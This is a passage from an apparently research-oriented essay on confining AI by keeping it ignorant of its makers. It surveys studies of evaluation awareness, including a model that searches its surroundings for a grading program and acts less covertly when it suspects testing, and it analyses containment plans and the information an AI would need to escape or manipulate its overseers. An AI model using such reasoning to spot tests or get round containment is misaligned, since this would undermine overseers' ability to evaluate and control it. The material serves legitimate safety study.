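- **Simple laws.** Reality is the first place the AI has been that both contains the AI and follows laws simple enough to make a complete world. Earlier places looked like video games with an AI attached.

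An AI that has only ever been in one sandbox could not use most of this list. It has no earlier environments to compare with the sandbox, and it could not recognise a realistic human response to a trade unless it already knew how humans trade. titotal made a similar objection in the discussion of his essay, asking how an AI could know that it had reached the base level of reality when we do not know this about our own universe.

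The objection is weaker against the point about size, because the AI needs no other world for comparison, only a rough idea of how large it is itself. Suppose it knows that its own calculations use a trillion numbers, and it finds that a billion are enough to describe everything in its world. The machine that runs it cannot be part of that world, so there must be something outside. The AI would still learn almost nothing about what the outside is like.

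An AI could detect a crude simulation, but it could never be certain that it was outside every simulation. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that humans cannot rule out that they live in one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence might wonder whether its makers' world is also simulated, but they see no reason for it to expect those more distant simulators to care how it treats humans.

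Chalmers also argues that small simulations are hard to keep small. If a simulation contained only New York, a New Yorker back from San Francisco would need detailed memories of the trip, which the simulation would have to generate. A long video call with someone in California would require a simulated Californian. Chalmers is discussing simulated people, and an AI that has never travelled or telephoned anyone would need much less. But if a sandbox refers to places outside it, its makers must either model those places in detail or leave gaps that a careful reasoner might find.

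### Whether present models recognise a test

Yudkowsky and Soares note that today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have measured how good current models are at it. A model must infer one bit about its overseers: whether they are testing it or using it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts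 of models using tools to carry out tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. If a model's ratings are normally distributed, a score of 0.89 means that it could correctly classify about 81 per cent of an even mix of tests and real use. Each answer would then provide about 0.3 of the one bit needed to tell a test from real use. Unprompted awareness may be lower, because Li and colleagues asked the question directly and chose the wording that worked best for each model.

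Some of this skill comes from noticing format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with publicly available parameters. On chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like test questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One of Google's Gemma models dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because it labelled almost anything formatted like a test as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists other clues that appear in models' reasoning, including mock websites, artificial names and well-known test questions remembered from training.

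Models also mention being evaluated without being asked. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes tests, carried out with OpenAI, of whether models secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares early and late versions of a model from a training run meant only to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2.0 per cent of responses in the early version and 20.6 per cent in the late one. Experiments on a related model, OpenAI's o3, showed that such reasoning made it less likely to act covertly.

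A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examines the same run more closely. The model's mentions of being tested for good behaviour rose in tests of good behaviour but stayed at zero in tests of ability. In both kinds of test, however, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, and it began to search its surroundings for a grading program. Nobody had set out to teach it to look for evidence of its overseers. The speculation increased in at least one test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the change.

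Apollo Research reports that models often wrongly guessed the purpose of a test or the behaviour that the testers wanted. OpenAI checked samples of real ChatGPT use and found speculation about scoring or monitoring in about 0.03 per cent of replies. None of those replies showed that the model knew it was in real use.

Tests are harder to recognise when researchers write less of their content. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had new models write another. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in ordinary use, and much less often than in conventional tests. The artifacts that give tests away therefore seem to come largely from the people who write them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly found that Beam mentioned being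 tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in a test of prompts designed to get round its rules, but it warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found evidence of a gap between what six open models detect internally and what their answers reveal. Each model's internal activity contained a pattern that distinguished tests from real use better than chance, with a best score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of the models' answers to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did. The test questions and the real conversations also differed in format, so the pattern may partly reflect that difference.

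### Recognition and deduction

These measurements are weak evidence about what a confined superintelligence could deduce, because every model tested had learned about humans, laboratories and tests in training. The clearest sign is that OpenAI's model, in its reasoning across five of the tests, mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an organisation that studies AI safety, but it had not written these tests, and the model seemed to use its name for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. The model had read about such organisations and associated them with tests like these.

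The developers of the Olmo models have published versions from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could follow this knowledge as it developed. The earliest version, which had only learned to predict text, already had the pattern that separates tests from real use. The pattern became clearer after training on example conversations and changed little after that. Nayan and colleagues likewise found that training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07. Size would probably have mattered more if recognising tests depended mainly on reasoning power.

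*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when their reasoning shows no sign that they are aware of being evaluated. Makers who want to keep an AI ignorant therefore may not be able to tell from its written reasoning what it has learned about them.

The experiments on authors have the same limitation, since they relied on a large stock of facts about people that a carefully isolated AI would lack. The poor results for format and purpose also do not establish a limit on what a superintelligence could deduce, because it might find patterns in the same transcripts that current models miss.

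A vintage model would be a better subject in one respect, because nothing written before 1913 describes a benchmark for language models. But its training text would still contain a great deal about people who test other people, including examinations, inspectors and detectives. Programs that learn a game such as Go only by playing against themselves get no information about humans beyond the game. They cannot put a hypothesis about their makers into words, however, so researchers would have to look for one in their behaviour or internal activity.

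## Early plans to contain an AI by keeping it ignorant

Keeping an AI from learning about its makers is a different task from keeping it from affecting them. An inward leak is information about the outside reaching the AI, and an outward leak is information or influence from the AI reaching the outside. A barrier against one may not stop the other. For example, a radio that can only receive sends nothing out but lets in every broadcast.

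Computer scientists first worked on stopping programs from leaking data. In 1973 the American computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could let another person's program work on private data without the program passing the data on, which he called the confinement problem. The program has to read the data to do its job, so the data's owner doesn't mind what it learns. Most early plans for confining a superintelligence also focused on output, and only some also included measures to keep the AI ignorant.

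### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the best-known plan for limiting leaks in both directions. He presented it in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York about the possibility that machines will design ever more intelligent machines. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, lists its four rules:

- The makers create the AI in a simulated world.
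- The simulation contains no "red pills". In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill takes the hero out of a simulated world, and Chalmers wanted no action inside the simulation to have that effect.
- The simulation receives no external input.
- The makers go slow.

The makers would watch the minds in the simulation, but those minds should not be able to tell how the makers react. According to Wood, Chalmers called "preventing information from leaking in" the key to a controllable singularity.

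Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins his account of the plan with information leaking out of the AI's environment rather than into it. His ideal is a virtual environment from which nothing can leak out, but he soon calls it "impossible, or at least pointless". However clever the AI is, it must have some effect on its makers to be useful or interesting, and whatever they see when they watch it has leaked out. They could prevent this only by never looking, which would leave them no reason to run the simulation.

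This verdict shows only that information has to come out. It is not an argument against keeping an AI ignorant, because makers can watch a simulation without sending anything back in.

Chalmers considers what information might leak in to a confined AI because people would control whether it got out. Its makers could presumably give it more access to the world whenever they chose, so containment would depend on their judgement. An AI that knew about them and could talk to them could offer them things such as cures for diseases, and a superintelligence could work out what would persuade them. He thinks it could influence people who were only watching it, without talking to them, because human texts would teach it enough psychology. He concludes that the makers must not communicate with the AI or give it information about themselves.

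Designers cannot keep everything from a confined AI, because it can draw inferences from the design of its world. Chalmers therefore advises them to minimise quirks and any hint that someone designed the world. In a footnote, he jokes about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for signs of their creators' weaknesses. He expects a superintelligence to find hints its makers overlooked. Even without any, it might plan for the possibility that designers of various sorts exist. He concludes that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible, although the method might work for a while with less capable systems and is safer than giving them bodies.

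Chalmers's pessimism seems too strong for an AI with which nobody communicates. If the makers invent the simulation's physics, the way objects fall inside it gives the AI almost no evidence about gravity outside. From traces of the simulation's design, the AI could infer that it has makers, that they economise on computing and perhaps that they count in tens, but not what a particular overseer is likely to do. His pessimism is much more plausible for an AI that converses with its overseers, because every reply is evidence about the person who wrote it.

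### What the simulated world gives away

Chalmers considers two ways of building the simulated world, which would reveal different information to the AI. In one, the makers simulate physics in such detail that the AI's own brain is part of the world. This would take an enormous amount of computing and let the AI find and study its own workings. If people designed those workings, they would contain many traces of that design.

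The makers could instead simulate a simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as video games do. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains. Chalmers expects them to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that the mind is not part of the physical world. But an inhabitant who thought that all thinking needs machinery would find none big enough in its world. This design takes less computation and hides how the AI works, but it may reveal that there is an outside world.

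The process used to create an AI can also leak information to it. According to Wood, Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most promising route to greater intelligence. If the overseers choose which creatures survive, their choices pass on information about their preferences. Keeping one lineage in a thousand can pass on up to 10 bits, and ten such rounds up to 100. The survivors need not know any of this, but their dispositions would suit the overseers. To avoid this leak, the overseers would have to let conditions inside the simulation determine which creatures survive.

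Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who commented on Wood's post, doubted that anyone could run such a world without input. System administrators constantly have to adjust systems far simpler than an AI, so a virtual world that could grow an AI would need "constant data input and meddling". The simulated physics would not cause these adjustments, so a careful inhabitant might notice them.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to his critics, Chalmers suggests that simulations nobody observes would be less dangerous. He is discussing advanced beings who might run millions of simulated universes and only gather statistics at the end. Human makers could do the same, which would remove most opportunities to react to the AI, but they would learn much less about whether it was safe, which was the purpose of the exercise.

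Chalmers would keep an AI ignorant only while it was being tested. He would slow development by giving the first AIs a strong aversion to creating successors, so that the makers could study each generation before allowing the next. If the makers were satisfied, they would lower the barriers step by step, first allowing limited communication and later access to the physical world.

### Plans that mainly limit output

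The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to make Chalmers's proposal more precise in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He defined the AI confinement problem as preventing an AI from exchanging information with the outside without permission, whether through official channels or ones its keepers had not anticipated. The definition covers information going in as well as out, but his best-known proposals restrict what the AI can say. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes one in which the AI answers only a few yes/no questions, and a secure procedure shuffles the answers before anyone reads them so that the AI cannot use them to manipulate the reader.

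Twenty yes-or-no answers convey at most 20 bits, but the questions can convey far more. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows the language. Twenty questions of 200 words each contain about 20,000 letters, so they could give the AI about 20,000 bits. Most of those bits would concern the subject of the questions, but identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33. Restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers can make manipulation very hard, but the AI can still learn about the outside world from the questions.

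Yampolskiy also proposed disguising the AI's source code and hardware, and running its important parts in an encrypted form that it could compute with but not examine. This is closer to Chalmers's advice about quirks. It would hide one of the largest collections of design artifacts in any sandbox, but not the artifacts in the AI's tasks and rewards.

Yampolskiy did not expect the protocol to work indefinitely. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He also thought nobody should ever release such an AI, even one that seemed benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the first one were benign.

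*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. This definition limits the AI's output but not its input. An oracle that people consult about medicine or economics has to know about patients or markets, so ignorance can play only a small part in its safety. According to the paper, an oracle is potentially dangerous, though perhaps less so than an unrestricted AI.

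Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed both directions two years later, under different names. By "informational containment" he means restricting the information that leaves the box, which is the opposite of what the phrase means here. He treats limits on what the AI can learn as one form of "stunting", which also includes running it on slow hardware.

Bostrom doubts that keeping an AI ignorant would work reliably, and he thinks it would be unwise to make this the main safeguard. He suggests that a superior mind with no library might learn a great deal from its own source code and circuitry. It might also assume that simpler worlds are more likely, imagine which laws of physics would produce planets, life and societies, and then consider how those societies would try to control an AI.

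His argument from source code is much stronger than his argument from simple laws. Source code contains evidence about its makers, some of it easy to read. Reasoning from simple laws to societies is as hard to compute as the argument from the existence of apples, and it would leave a reasoner with a wide range of possible societies and no evidence to choose between them. The reasoner might usefully learn that makers tend to be cautious or to run tests, but it would have no grounds for singling out one maker's habits.

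### Hiding the outside world

A year before the *Guidelines*, the same three computer scientists pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that an AI has to know, or at least guess, that an outside world exists before it can want to influence it. Keeping the AI from suspecting this would be a deeper protection than withholding useful facts, because an AI that had never thought of an outside world would not look for those facts.

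Babcock and colleagues give the fullest early treatment of information leaking in to a confined AI in the *Guidelines*. They first list obviously sensitive material, such as personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the AI's own software. A more sophisticated AI could learn psychology from novels and about its surroundings from physics. One that could do experiments might work out its environment without any texts, as humanity did.

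They propose measures of three strengths. The light version withholds sensitive material, perhaps with a filter to catch what researchers overlook in large collections of data. Some developers now similarly remove dangerous topics from a language model's training text. The medium version lets the AI interact only with a virtual environment, or some other precisely defined domain, that contains few clues about the outside. They suggest that DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games arguably already worked like this. The heavy version runs all the AI's computations inside a virtual world and requires a proof that a complete description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. They doubt that anyone could produce such a proof.

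People build the virtual world, so their choices shape its description, and a proof that the AI would stay ignorant of the outside world would have to limit everything those choices reveal. Choosing worlds at random would help. If the makers generated a thousand random worlds and picked their favourite, the pick itself would reveal at most 10 bits about them. But the procedure that generated the worlds would also be evidence, and so would the AI's own code, which would be part of the description. The proof would have to cover every digit of that code, which might run to millions of digits.

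A critic might call this "security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Babcock and colleagues reply that researchers control all the information a contained AI learns from, whereas the designer of an ordinary product cannot control what attackers read. Researchers do control the files they supply, but they have less control over the evidence people leave without noticing, such as the timing of replies and the disappearance of bugs. Babcock and colleagues had already warned of unintended input channels in their 2016 paper.

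One of the medium measures prevents the AI from accumulating information about its researchers from one run to the next. If each run leaked one independent bit about an overseer, an AI with a lasting memory could in principle identify that person among eight billion after 33 runs, given a list to compare the bits with. An AI that lost its memory after each run would never have more than one bit.

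Babcock and colleagues cite Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, against Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data. George argued that knowledge has to be acquired gradually, through a great deal of observation. Babcock and colleagues thought that theory could not yet settle the question for practical purposes.

Jacob Cannell's 2022 LessWrong essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposed a more elaborate simulated world. A simbox is a simulation sandbox in which AI agents grow up together in a detailed world, with no knowledge of computers or of being simulated. The makers observe which designs produce agents that care about others, and develop those designs further. The agents' ignorance is supposed to make the test safe. It is also supposed to make the results reliable, because agents who do not suspect a test have no reason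 to fake good behavior.

However, the simulated society has to resemble a human one to be a good test of how AIs will treat humans. The agents would therefore learn a lot about human-like psychology. They would not know that it applied to their overseers, but if they ever suspected that their world had a maker, they might well guess that the maker resembled them. Many human religions have imagined gods with human tempers and desires. The agents could then treat their experience of one another as evidence about the people outside.

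### A sealed room instead of an ignorant mind

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a different safeguard for an idealised AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI's work is divided into episodes, and it cares only about the reward the operator gives it during the current one. The room stays sealed until the episode ends. Any effect the AI has on the outside world therefore comes too late to change its reward, so it has no incentive to seek influence there.

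The design restricts outward leaks during an episode and relies very little on ignorance. It does not limit what the AI learns about physics, its makers or the outside world, and the AI's overseer sits next to it. Its safety depends on the AI not coming to believe that events outside the room could change its reward before the door opens. Cohen and his colleagues encourage the right belief with a prior that penalises hypotheses that have to store more information. They assume that hypotheses that track the outside world during an episode need more storage. If that assumption fails, nothing else in the design prevents the AI from using what it knows.

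The plans therefore leave very different things for a confined superintelligence to work out:

| Plan | Laws of nature outside | Makers | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world of Chalmers | Little, if the makers invent its physics | That they exist, and some habits of design | Nothing, unless they intervene |
| Oracle of Armstrong and colleagues | Whatever its library contains | Whatever its library contains | What they ask about and how they word it |
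| Game-like environment of Babcock and colleagues | Little, since games copy physics loosely | Some habits of design, and what they find worth simulating | Little, if it forgets each run |
| Cannell's simbox | A good deal, if everyday physics resembles ours | A good deal, if the simulated people resemble them | Nothing, unless they intervene |
| Sealed room of Cohen and co-authors | No limit | No limit | A great deal, since the operator is in the room |

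### What an ignorant AI could be good for

Keeping an AI ignorant also limits its usefulness. Let W now stand for the facts about our world that the makers want to know. By the data-processing inequality, the AI's answer A cannot contain more information about W than its inputs O do. It cannot contain more than its own entropy either, so

I(W;A) ≤ the smaller of I(W;O) and H(A)

Suppose one of a million molecules would cure a disease, and all are equally likely at first. To name the right one reliably, an AI needs about 20 bits of relevant evidence in its inputs and must give an answer of about 20 bits. If its makers cut off either channel, it can do no better than guess. A prior that happened to suit our world could make up for some of the missing input. A preference for simplicity may do this for the laws of physics, but the molecule that cures a human disease need not be the simplest on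 the list.

Some work avoids the dilemma because it doesn't depend on facts about our world. A proof of a theorem or a faster method for sorting a list is valid whatever lies outside the sandbox. The makers could describe such tasks in formal notation and check the results mechanically. They could also study an ignorant AI to learn how AIs of its kind behave, which is what Chalmers and Cannell mainly wanted.

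For other work, the makers have to give the AI some information, but they can choose what. An AI that designs a molecule needs to know chemistry and the shape of a protein, but not who will read its answer. Facts about people would help it more in dealing with its overseers than facts about nature, so makers could reveal the laws of physics at fairly low risk. Some risk remains because the AI can learn about its makers from their requests, as it can from other artifacts. An AI that received a request about one disease from a list of a thousand would get up to 10 bits about the makers' concerns, and would also learn that they have bodies and fall ill.

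The dilemma is worst when the AI's job concerns people. Babcock and colleagues discuss value learning, in which an AI learns what humans want so that it can pursue those things. This requires information about human preferences, which would also help the AI manipulate humans. The researchers hope that some selection of preferences might give the AI enough to learn from without enabling manipulation, but they expect value learning to weaken any safeguard based on hiding information.

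Makers could try to avoid the problem by testing an ignorant copy of the AI and giving the facts to another, but the tested copy would be in a different situation from the informed one. An AI that has never heard of its overseers cannot show how it would treat them, and good behaviour when it has no opportunity to mislead people is weak evidence of how it would behave when it has many. Chalmers's gradual relaxation has the same limitation at each step, though smaller steps should lead to smaller surprises.

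### Observation and control

Ignorance protects because a mind can steer events precisely only if it knows how they stand. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two physicists, proved a general limit of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measure control by how far a controller reduces the uncertainty about a system's state. Let X be the state at the start, C the action that the controller takes and X′ the state afterwards. Then

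H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_open is the most the controller could reduce the system's entropy without observing the system. The other term is the information that the action contains about the starting state, which cannot exceed what the controller has observed. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it reduce the entropy by at most one more bit.

The proof groups the occasions by which action the controller takes. Within a group, the controller does the same thing whatever the state, so it is in effect acting blindly and can remove at most ΔH_open bits of uncertainty. The groups' initial uncertainty averages H(X|C). Combining the groups cannot bring the final uncertainty below their average, so H(X′) is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting this from H(X) gives the bound.

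For example, a thief can see how the three ten-digit wheels of a combination lock are set but doesn't know the combination. The distance X from the current setting to the one that opens the lock has 1,000 equally likely values, so its entropy is 9.97 bits. Turning the wheels blindly changes X by a fixed amount and leaves 1,000 equally likely values, so the entropy reduction, ΔH_open, is zero.

A thief who glimpses the first digit of the combination gains 3.32 bits, which leaves 100 possibilities, or 6.64 bits. One attempt then has a one in a hundred chance of opening the lock. To be sure of opening it on the first attempt, the thief needs all 9.97 bits. A more intelligent thief needs just as many, because the combination has no pattern to discover.

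A superintelligence that had seen nothing of the outside world could plan for the mere possibility that it had designers, as Chalmers suggests, but it would have to choose its actions without knowing what those designers were like. It would succeed only if the same action happened to work on many kinds of designers. Chalmers's confidence that it would get out therefore depends on an assumption he does not defend, about which designers are possible and how alike they are.

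### Where ignorance stops protecting

Ignorance affects only one of the bound's two terms. A thief with bolt cutters can open the lock without knowing its combination, which removes all 9.97 bits of uncertainty. An ignorant AI would be dangerous if it had actions like this, which produce the same result in many different worlds.

Babcock and colleagues rely on an influential argument that suggests an AI needs to know very little to want to take such actions. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, with better abilities and without being switched off, so an AI with almost any goal might pursue these things. It could work this out in its sandbox by reasoning alone. But to know where resources are or how to get them, it would need particular facts about the outside. Keeping an AI ignorant therefore does little to prevent dangerous motives, but considerably more to prevent it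 from acting on them successfully.

Keeping an AI ignorant offers less protection against damage. Touchette and Lloyd's result limits how far a controller can reduce uncertainty, and careless destruction usually increases it. Someone can smash a watch without any of the information needed to repair it. An ignorant AI with real power over the outside world could do great harm without steering towards anything in particular, and its makers would have to prevent this by limiting its output.

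The bound also counts bits regardless of what depends on them. The same lock could secure a gym locker or a store of dangerous viruses, and opening it takes 9.97 bits in either case. An overseer's decision whether to release an AI has only two outcomes, so it involves at most one bit. Makers therefore cannot assume that a small leak would have small consequences.

Averages also hide rare successes. A thief who makes one blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of opening the lock. If a thousand thieves each made one guess at a different lock, the chance that at least one lock opened would be 63 per cent. A single failure of containment might be irreversible, so the number of AIs that developers confine and the number of attempts each one gets matter as much as how little any of them knows.

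Attempts also provide information when their results are visible. A thief who can see whether the lock has opened learns only about 0.01 bits on average from the first guess, but is certain to find the combination within 1,000 guesses. This is one reason for Chalmers's rule that the minds inside must not be able to tell how their makers react. An AI that could see how overseers responded to its behaviour could learn about them by trial and error, even if nobody told it anything.

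Yudkowsky's story, which Babcock and colleagues cite in their discussion of hiding information, is a poor test of such plans because its aliens never try to keep humanity ignorant. They send lessons for thousands of years, and the humans gain influence over the aliens' world only after two-way contact begins. If the aliens had followed Chalmers's rules, the humans would have received no grids and would have had only the design of their own universe to reason from.

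But Chalmers also meant to communicate with his AI eventually, as anyone who wants practical advice from one must. The story gives more reason to worry about that stage. By the time the humans can reply, they have had ages to model the aliens' minds and decide what they most need to find out, so they can use far more of the information in each message than an unprepared listener could. They also think much faster than the aliens, which gives them far longer to consider each message. Chalmers suggests slowing the simulation's clock as a humane alternative to switching off minds that might be conscious. Slowing it would also limit how much the AI could think between replies.
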